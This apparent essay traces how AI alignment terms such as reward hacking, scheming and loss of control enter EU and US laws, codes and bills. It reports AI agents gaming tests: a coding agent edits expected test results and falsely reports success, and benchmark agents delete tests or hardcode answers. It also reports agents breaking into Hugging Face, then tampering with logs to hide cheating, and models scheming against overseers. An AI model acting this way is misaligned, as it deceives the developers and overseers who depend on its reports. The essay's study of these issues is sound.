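# How AI Alignment Terms Enter Laws and Standards, and What Changes on the Way

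## The technical terms, the legal texts and how a change of meaning is judged

AI alignment is the study of whether artificial intelligence systems do what their developers, their users or people in general want. Researchers have developed terms for the ways systems fail at this. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. Scheming means that an AI system hides its aims or abilities from its overseers in order to pursue those aims. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify or stop a system. Over the past few years, lawmakers and standards bodies have adopted many of these terms, sometimes with the original definition, sometimes with a new one and sometimes with none.

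An engineer and a lawyer can therefore read the same word and have different events in mind, which is awkward for a developer who must test for or report such an event. A harder question is whether the wording has affected what regulators require of developers.

### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. Developers train the model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this process. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After weeks or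 months, this produces a base model that has learned a broad range of patterns.

Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In one part, the model learns from more examples, of a narrower kind. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

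The algorithm responds only to the score. If a developer wants working software but rewards passing tests, the algorithm will favor code that passes the tests, even if the software does not work. Much of the alignment vocabulary describes what can go wrong when the score differs from what the developer wants.

Developers usually combine a model with other software into a system before releasing it. In the example Bengio and colleagues give, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system built around several models, with a chat interface and web access. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools, creating files or acting on the web. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after release. It is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Bengio and colleagues also found that models more often distinguish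 tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which weakens any legal duty that a developer can meet by testing.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. It prefers "propensity" to "alignment" as the less loaded term. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives as an example of a propensity a model's tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present false information as fact.

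Ability and inclination are easy to distinguish in theory but harder to separate in a test, because a model that does something harmful has shown both. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) separated them in *PropensityBench*. They gave an agent a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, told it that both would achieve the same result, and warned it against using the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors the agent had not caused, while the researchers applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Since both tools could do the job, the agent's choice between them reflected inclination rather than ability.

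Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% under pressure on the researchers' measure of choosing the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocuous name but left its function and warnings unchanged. The models are from 2025, so the percentages are dated. The effect of the name is the more useful finding, because it shows that a propensity score means little without a description of the test situation.

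In the usual statistical model of test scores, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in θ − b, where θ is the subject's ability and b is the difficulty of the task, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends that model to propensities. Each task has a lower bound b<sub>l</sub> and an upper bound b<sub>u</sub>, and an AI model is expected to succeed when its propensity θ lies between them. For example, a model may fail some tasks because it is too averse to risk and others because it is not averse enough. A legal maximum therefore suits a dangerous capability but is awkward for many propensities.

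Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity, meaning that an aligned model tends to use its abilities in ways that fit human intentions, values or norms. They add that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so the word is incomplete until someone specifies whose intentions, values or norms are meant. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) applies this criticism to the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It argues that an audit for demographic bias and an audit for the ability to self-replicate may need very different methods, and that the Act's text on auditing gives no principled basis for distinguishing them.

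### What each kind of document can oblige a developer to do

Alignment terms appear in documents with very different legal force. The order below runs from strongest to weakest, except that a bill is ranked by what it would require if passed.

| Document | What it can oblige a developer to do |
|---|---|
| Article of a statute | Whatever the article requires, on pain of the statute's penalties |
| Recital (a paragraph of an EU law's preamble) | Nothing by itself; courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles |
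| Bill | Nothing until a legislature passes it |
| Code of practice | Nothing unless the developer signs; a signatory commits to the code's measures |
| International standard | Nothing unless a law or a contract calls for it |
| ISO technical report, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing; it is informative only |
| Political declaration | Nothing; it commits governments, and only politically |
| Testimony to a legislature | Nothing; it may persuade the people who write the law |

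Only the texts in the first row bind a developer without someone taking a further step. The well-known phrase "alignment with human intent", for example, appears in Recital 110, in a list of risks that international approaches have picked out for attention. The recital is part of the AI Act's preamble, so a developer cannot breach it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the hardest document to classify, because it is voluntary but the duties behind it are binding. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind the providers they cover whether or not they sign the Code. Providers may show compliance with the Act by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and under the Code's own objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The *Overview* dates the Commission's enforcement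 from 2 August 2026. Where the Act and the Code's glossary define the same term differently, the Act prevails. The chairs of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed when drafting it that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the relevant duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Bills pose the opposite problem, because their language can be severe even though they have no legal force unless enacted. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 September 2025. The text as introduced is good evidence of what the two senators wanted, but it does not bind developers. If enacted in that form, it would require developers of advanced systems to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights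 on request. It would bar them from deploying a system until they complied, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

### Four ways a term can change

A term's meaning has changed if some realistic event falls under the technical definition but not the legal wording, or the reverse. If nobody can find such an event, the drafter has only shortened the term. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. "What a model can do" is shorter but covers the same cases, so a drafter could use it without changing the meaning.

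**Widening** brings in cases that the technical term leaves out. The Code's list of model propensities includes "lack of performance reliability". A model that gets sums wrong because it never learned arithmetic is unreliable, but under the distinction Romero and colleagues draw, it lacks a capability rather than having a propensity. The practical effect is probably slight, because the Code treats both capabilities and propensities as possible sources of risk.

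**Narrowing** leaves out cases that the technical term includes. Researchers usually call a system advanced because of what it can do. Under S. 2938, a system is advanced only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a system trained with fewer operations falls outside the bill even if it can do the same things as one that is covered. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law.

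A **change of subject** occurs when a word comes to describe a different thing, such as the operator instead of the model, or the outcome instead of the behaviour that led to it. In the survey by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for example, "systemic risk" means risks that arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what AI can do. In the AI Act, it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These senses are nearly opposite, and the difference is not due to ignorance, since Bengio chaired both the survey and one of the working groups behind the Code, which uses the Act's sense.

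The meaning of "safety" has changed in a similar way without lawyers' involvement. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes AI developers for equating safety with a system's meeting its intent, whereas safety engineers keep the two apart. The distinction is useful because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still injure someone.

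**Loss of cause** affects terms whose definitions include an explanation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) defines reward hacking as an agent optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Without the reward signal, the definition covers any agent that acts against its designer's intent, including one that misread an instruction or has an ordinary bug. Loss of cause is therefore often a form of widening, but it deserves a separate name because the remedy depends on the cause. A developer who knows that the reward was faulty can repair it, while one who knows only that the system misbehaved may add a filter and leave the fault in place. A regulator can still have good reason to drop the cause, because anyone can inspect an altered file, whereas the reason a model altered it may stay in dispute for months.

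### A coding agent and its tests

Each definition can be applied to the same example. A developer gives a coding agent a program that fails several automated tests and tells it to make them pass. The developer does not say whether the agent may edit the tests. The agent can read, change and run every file, including the test files. It replaces the expected results in the test file with the faulty program's output and runs the tests again, and they pass. The agent reports success to the developer, but the fault in the program remains.

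Nobody has established what reward the model received in training, whether the agent's written reasoning mentions the edit, whether the program was put into use or whether anyone was harmed. A definition may depend on any of these facts.

The case is realistic. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks whose written specification contradicts the tests, so an agent can pass only by departing from the specification. The shortcuts they observed ranged from simple changes to the tests to more elaborate tricks in the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a category for changes to the tests, their data or their expected outputs. It also contains a transcript in which an agent was told it did not have to modify the tests, so it left them alone and wrote a separate test file.

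Gabor and colleagues measured how often such things happen, using 154 programming problems and a test script that the agent was free to edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Google's Gemini CLI altered the test files in 0.7% of runs (one run) and deleted them in 3.4%. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did neither. The other nine problems had defective tests, some of which rejected valid answers. On these problems, the three agents wrote the answers to known tests directly into their programs in 22% to 44% of runs. Nine problems is a tiny sample and the agents ran on 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

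In the single altered run, Gemini changed the test script, but its program was correct even by the original script. Gabor and colleagues still counted the run as reward hacking. They put the deletions in a milder category because, they reasoned, Gemini had probably learned in training to tidy up its own test files. *SpecBench* (2026) ignores changes to files and measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. A correct program shows no gap, so the same run is reward hacking by one published measure and not by the other, even before any legislature has used the term. A claim that a law changed a term's meaning therefore has to specify which technical meaning it changed.

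### Why counting words misleads

Counting alignment terms in legal texts is a poor way to gauge the influence of alignment research, because "alignment" is also an ordinary word for agreement or fit. It occurs once in S. 2938, in a passage about the plan for permanent federal oversight that the Secretary of Energy would send to Congress. The plan's recommendations must ensure "alignment between identified risks and regulatory responses", which concerns how well regulation fits the risks, not the aims of AI systems. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's overview describes the Code's copyright chapter as ensuring "alignment with EU copyright law".

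Counting words also misses relevant passages. S. 2938's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended. This is one of the most central concerns of alignment research, but the clause doesn't use the word "alignment". A search for that word would find one match in the bill, in a different sentence. Searching for "agent" is also unreliable, because in a passage on chemical weapons it means a poison.

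## How technical words reach lawmakers: hearings, expert drafters and copied text

If word counts mislead, it makes more sense to trace a phrase from the researchers who use it to the bill or code that contains it. Some researchers explain their terms to legislators at hearings, and some draft the rules themselves. But in the United States, drafters have taken much of the wording from earlier bills, and copied text is far better evidence of where a phrase came from than a hearing is.

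### Hearings

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee questioned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Richard Blumenthal presided (U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023), and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican.

Anyone searching that hearing for a senator's vocabulary has to be careful with the introductory remarks. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists them under Blumenthal's name, and they lament "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". Blumenthal then explained to the room that ChatGPT had written them and voice-cloning software had read them out.

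The senators and witnesses spent most of the session on elections, jobs, bias, copyright and harmful content. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote of "safe and beneficial AI", which is too broad to test a model against. But when a senator asked what rules he would write, he proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus was less worried about that kind of ability. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* quotes him as saying "we don't have machines that can really, for example, self-improve themselves". The summary from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), led with election integrity and company liability.

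In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from people better placed to explain alignment: Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. Bengio named alignment as one of four things governments could influence, and explained it as making sure that AI systems act as intended and in agreement with human values and norms. A senator could easily have missed that these are two different goals, since a system can do what its developer intended and still violate other people's values.

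Two years later Blumenthal and Hawley introduced S. 2938, whose clause on unintended goals expresses the idea without using the word. The hearings are a plausible source, because the same two senators led them, but by 2025 a Senate aide could also have found the idea in many reports and newspaper articles.

Some members of the House had started using the word "aligned" themselves. At a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on competition with China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". It would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to be aligned with human values. That wording is fine as a description of a research goal, but as a legal duty it would leave a court to decide whose values count.

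The hearing of 30 September 2026 was about a specific incident that July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs.

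Researchers would call the first part reward hacking and would at least consider calling the second part scheming, but Painter mostly described events. In his written statement (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), he stressed the need for factual information about what people have "actually observed" from AI systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, did use the technical word "scheming". He told the senators that researchers already see it, and described it as models knowingly deceiving humans while they pursue other goals.

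Hawley, who chaired the hearing, replied with a principle from the law of damages: "if you break it, you pay for it." He also promoted a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He urged senators to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A strict liability rule doesn't need the word "scheming", because the company pays whether its agents schemed or malfunctioned. Hawley had already raised company liability in May 2023, so the testimony probably gave him new evidence for a position he already held.

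One exchange came closer to a technical idea. Hobbhahn had recommended preserving people's ability to inspect a model's reasoning. Senator Ruben Gallego understood the problem without needing a name for it, and asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not reliably follow. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", meaning it had already happened.

### The researchers who drafted the European Code

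In Europe, researchers wrote some of the text themselves. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the work of independent experts in a process open to many interested parties, with three separately authored chapters. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for the safety and security chapter, and the vice-chairs were Markus Anderljung, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl and Marta Ziosi.

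At least two of the nine also had leading roles on the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has chaired it from the start, and Privitera was lead writer of the first full edition, which came out in January 2025 while the Code's drafters were still at work.

This overlap proves that people who knew the research definitions well were in a position to use them, so unfamiliarity with the technical sense cannot explain any odd wording in the chapter. It does not prove that the drafters carried wording from one document to the other, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. They had to fit the Code to the AI Act, as their use of the Act's sense of "systemic risk" shows. More than a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others also gave input. Recital 110 of the Act already contained the best-known alignment phrase before any of this work began, in words close to those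 of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration.

A convincing case would need a term that the researchers favoured and the Act lacks. "Propensity" is the best candidate, because the Code lists model propensities among the sources of risk, whereas Recital 110 refers to capabilities, reliability and autonomy. But the evidence supports only the claim that AI researchers brought the word in, because many of them were using it by 2025, including many who had no connection to Bengio's survey.

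The drafters' choices affect companies that never attended a meeting. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

### California's two bills

"Loss of control" has a better-documented history. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with the letter and, a page later, uses the same words to explain the bill's purpose.

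Yet the phrase is missing from the definitions the committee then summarised. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" in terms of mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of such harm, such as the theft of model weights or a model's "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The bill was older than the letter, so the committee was using the letter's words to explain rules that the drafters had already based on criminal law and thresholds for casualties and damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation, so a lack of technical advice probably doesn't explain the phrase's absence.

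Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations. It relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the bill defines to include "loss of control."

The second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists what the drafters changed and why. They narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk".

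A dangerous capability is something a model can do, whereas SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

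A model might be able to run a cyberattack that could ruin a few small firms but could not plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. Researchers could reasonably call that a dangerous capability, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Merging the two terms therefore narrows the meaning, though probably only slightly. Large developers must still publish how they decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so the law keeps the technical concept in the duty that depends on it.

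A less conspicuous amendment had a larger effect by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts in the category for such thefts only if someone dies or is injured. If a thief quietly sells the weights and no one is hurt, the theft is not a reportable incident of that kind, even though a security engineer would regard the theft itself as the emergency. SB 53 also counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

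The committee attributes such gaps to negotiation, so they don't necessarily show that legislators misunderstood the technology. The Assembly's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), reproduces a letter in which three business groups welcomed the recent amendments and asked for more. Their complaints about the language were legal ones, such as the "inherently subjective nature" of the words that determine when a whistleblower is protected.

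Statutes can also take technical language from developers' own policies. In a letter of support reproduced in the same document, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework that sets risk thresholds, describes how it tests models against them and explains what it does about the results. Companies had been writing such documents for some time before California required them.

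### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois followed California. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 still used SB 1047's term "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 departs from SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped a similar requirement.

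The text then reached Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which was 269 pages long according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The following month Obernolte introduced a bill developed from it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has not become law.

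A proposal before Congress has definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and frontier AI framework that follow California's SB 53 almost clause by clause. The most telling match is the word "distinctive". Both texts say that a foundation model must be adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks", where most people would write "distinct" or "different". Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen that word independently, and California's drafters did not invent the wording either. In June 2023 the European Parliament used "distinctive tasks" in its proposed AI Act definition of "foundation model", a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many downstream tasks. The final Act replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and "distinctive" with "distinct".

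Someone also seems to have reformatted the federal bill in a hurry. It numbers its definitions, but later sections refer to them by letter, so "subsection (l)" apparently means definition 12. California letters its definitions, so the mismatch is consistent with the federal bill being modeled on a California text, although the letters could equally be left over from an earlier federal draft.

The federal FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's wording inexactly, and two of the differences change which cases it covers. SB 53 covers a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act instead covers assistance that is "not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list. Mediocre advice that nobody has published would therefore count only under the federal wording. The two texts differ less on expert-level help that is publicly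 available, because SB 53 separately excludes information that is already public.

The federal bill also omits the requirement of death or injury for two kinds of critical safety incident, the theft of model weights and loss of control. Its drafters may have deliberately struck the requirement or worked from a version of the text that never had it. The federal definition is closer to what an engineer would mean by an incident, and it shows that a narrowing industry won in one legislature does not automatically carry over to another.

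### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft federal bill to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model.

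The numbers are California's. What they are for has changed.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Level of harm | What the developer or government must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as of June 2024 | Vetoed | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Large developer publishes how it assesses and manages the risk |
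| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Same as SB 53 | Large developer publishes a framework and has it audited; licensed outside bodies assess the very largest |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision by the company | Same figures, but the risk must be imminent | Government must persuade a court before it can block a model |

A high threshold reduces what developers must disclose under SB 53, whereas in Anthropic's draft it reduces the government's power to stop a dangerous model. A drafter can therefore copy a definition word for word and still change what the law does by attaching a different consequence to it, which a side-by-side comparison of the definitions would not reveal.

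Critics focused on the draft's consequences. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the court would decide "without deference" to the evaluators or the Commerce Department. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Encode had accepted the draft's figures as a trigger for disclosure by co-sponsoring SB 53, which contains the same figures.

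Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override mostly the same state laws, but according to Hashim it lacks the restriction on suspending models. Hashim found parts of Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act, notably those on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

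*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals as a bill, and that the company had shared the result with a few congressional offices. He wrote that the threshold came "directly from existing standards in California law". The figures do match California law, but this does not answer the complaint about their new function. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and said the company would revise the language on state law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promised revision.

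Mowshowitz answered that the thresholds had always been a political compromise, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had since strengthened the case for lower ones. If so, copying creates a problem that has little to do with definitions. A number that legislators settled on in 2025, under pressure from industry and before the worst incidents, can look like an established standard a year later because it is already in a statute.

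Anthropic had offered legislators wording before. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's 2024 proposal that SB 1047 focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of prescribing how to prevent them. Developers understand the technical terms better than almost anyone, but they also have the most to gain from how the terms are used in law. Amodei has since distanced himself from the 2026 text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document.

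## Alignment with human intent and human values in European and international texts

A phrase about alignment moved from a diplomatic statement into the preamble of a European law while American drafters were copying definitions from one bill to the next. The Code of Practice then split the phrase in two. It is hard to judge what changed without knowing what researchers mean by alignment, and they use the term in at least three senses.

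### Three senses of alignment

Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to specify what is being aligned and to what. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the research by how it answers these two questions.

Jha and colleagues call one sense task reliability. An AI system is aligned in this sense if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. The definition applies to measurable behaviour on a task, and the target is what the developer intends. A chatbot that invents a court case is therefore misaligned, as is a vision model that describes a photograph wrongly. OpenAI used the word this way in its paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, when it described models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs as "not aligned with their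 users". The target there is the user rather than the developer, but Jha and colleagues treat the two versions as one sense.

Social judiciousness is a different standard, under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society in the settings where people use it. This moral standard comes from outside the company and applies to the model together with its surroundings. For example, a recommender system may be reliable at its task, maximising clicks exactly as its designers wished, but not be socially judicious because its users become addicted or polarised.

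The last sense is takeover avoidance, where a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The worry is that future systems much more capable than people would have an incentive to hide their objectives until nobody could interfere. Alignment in this sense concerns the system's own goal. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this line of research, around 2016, and other researchers and companies picked it up later.

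The three senses often call for the same work. Filtering the training data, for example, can reduce both social harms and takeover risk with little loss of usefulness. But reducing hallucination serves one sense and may harm another. It limits misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation can more easily deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform in a test. Jha and colleagues list this effect as an open research question and have not measured it, so the conflict is plausible but its size is unknown.

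In their other example, a developer trains a model until its written reasoning contains nothing that would offend a user. Jha and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) to argue that this training, which looks like an improvement in task reliability, may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model "to hide its intent". A law that told developers only to "improve alignment" would let them choose whichever sense of the term suited them.

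### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction the government published beforehand, said the meeting would focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It linked loss of control to advanced systems that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions". *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a government press release from the run-up to the summit, described loss of control as systems acting autonomously in a way that doesn't align with "our intentions or values". Both documents therefore named values and intentions as targets of alignment, and both used the word "our".

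*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) combines the two categories in one sentence, which says that substantial risks could come from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It drops "values" from the earlier wording and changes "our" to "human".

No public record explains the change. A reasonable guess is that 28 countries (including China, Saudi Arabia and the United States) and the European Union would have struggled to agree on whose values an AI system should follow, whereas "human intent" did not require them to choose. Elsewhere in the Declaration, the signatories affirmed that human rights, fairness, ethics and the mitigation of bias need attention. The Declaration therefore covers much of what Jha and colleagues call social judiciousness, but under other names and separately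 from alignment.

The alignment phrase itself was closer to takeover avoidance, because it was used to explain a problem of control. A summit roundtable chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo discussed whether very advanced AI could lead to a loss of human control and oversight. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), the participants thought the systems of the time were relatively easy to control, so they were concerned about later ones.

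The sentence only partly explains whose intent the governments meant. A person who uses a model to plan an attack also has a human intent, and a model that helps is aligned with it. The governments classed that danger as "intentional misuse", so the intent in the second half of the sentence presumably belongs to someone else, possibly the developer, the business that deploys the model, an honest user or the public.

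### Recital 110 and Annex XI of the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act the following year. Recital 110, as the European Commission publishes it, repeats fourteen words of the Declaration word for word, from "potential intentional misuse" to "human intent". The legislators accurately attributed the phrase to "international approaches", which also let them report a concern without defining it.

Much of the rest of the recital's list comes from the G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has the same passage about models making copies of themselves "or training other models". Both texts also refer to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", apparently missing a comma after "design". Like the word "distinctive" in the American bills, this shared oddity is stronger evidence of copying than a shared idea would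 be.

The legislators kept the wording of the alignment phrase but changed its role. At Bletchley, governments named misuse and problems of control as the two general ways frontier AI could cause harm, then said they were especially worried about both in biotechnology and cybersecurity. In the recital, misuse and control are a single item in a list, followed by separate items for weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias and other risks. A model that copies itself without permission is an obvious problem of control, so it is unclear what the legislators thought the first item added.

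The legislators also left out the Declaration's partial explanation of these problems, that people do not fully understand the models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict. They narrowed the phrase by applying it to general-purpose models, whereas the Declaration had also covered some specialised systems. A system built only to design proteins, for example, could fall under the Declaration's wording but not the recital's. The phrase did gain some legal use, since a court can consult the recital when deciding what counts as a systemic risk. The legislators still didn't specify whose intent they meant.

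The Act also uses "alignment" in a passage that does bind developers. *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document, where applicable, their adversarial testing and their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. Here alignment is work that engineers do, like fine-tuning, whereas in the recital it is a relation between a model and what people intend. A provider could therefore comply by describing its alignment work in detail, even if that work had failed completely.

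The Code of Practice drops even that use of the word. In the Code's transparency chapter, the European Commission refers providers to Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter for this part of the annex. Measure 10.1 calls for a detailed description of the "safety mitigations implemented" and doesn't mention alignment. Training a model to follow instructions more accurately is alignment in the task-reliability sense, but it is not obviously a safety mitigation, so Measure 10.1 is slightly narrower than the annex. The gap probably matters little in practice, because signatories must describe the model's training method in a separate report.

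### How the Code divides intent from values

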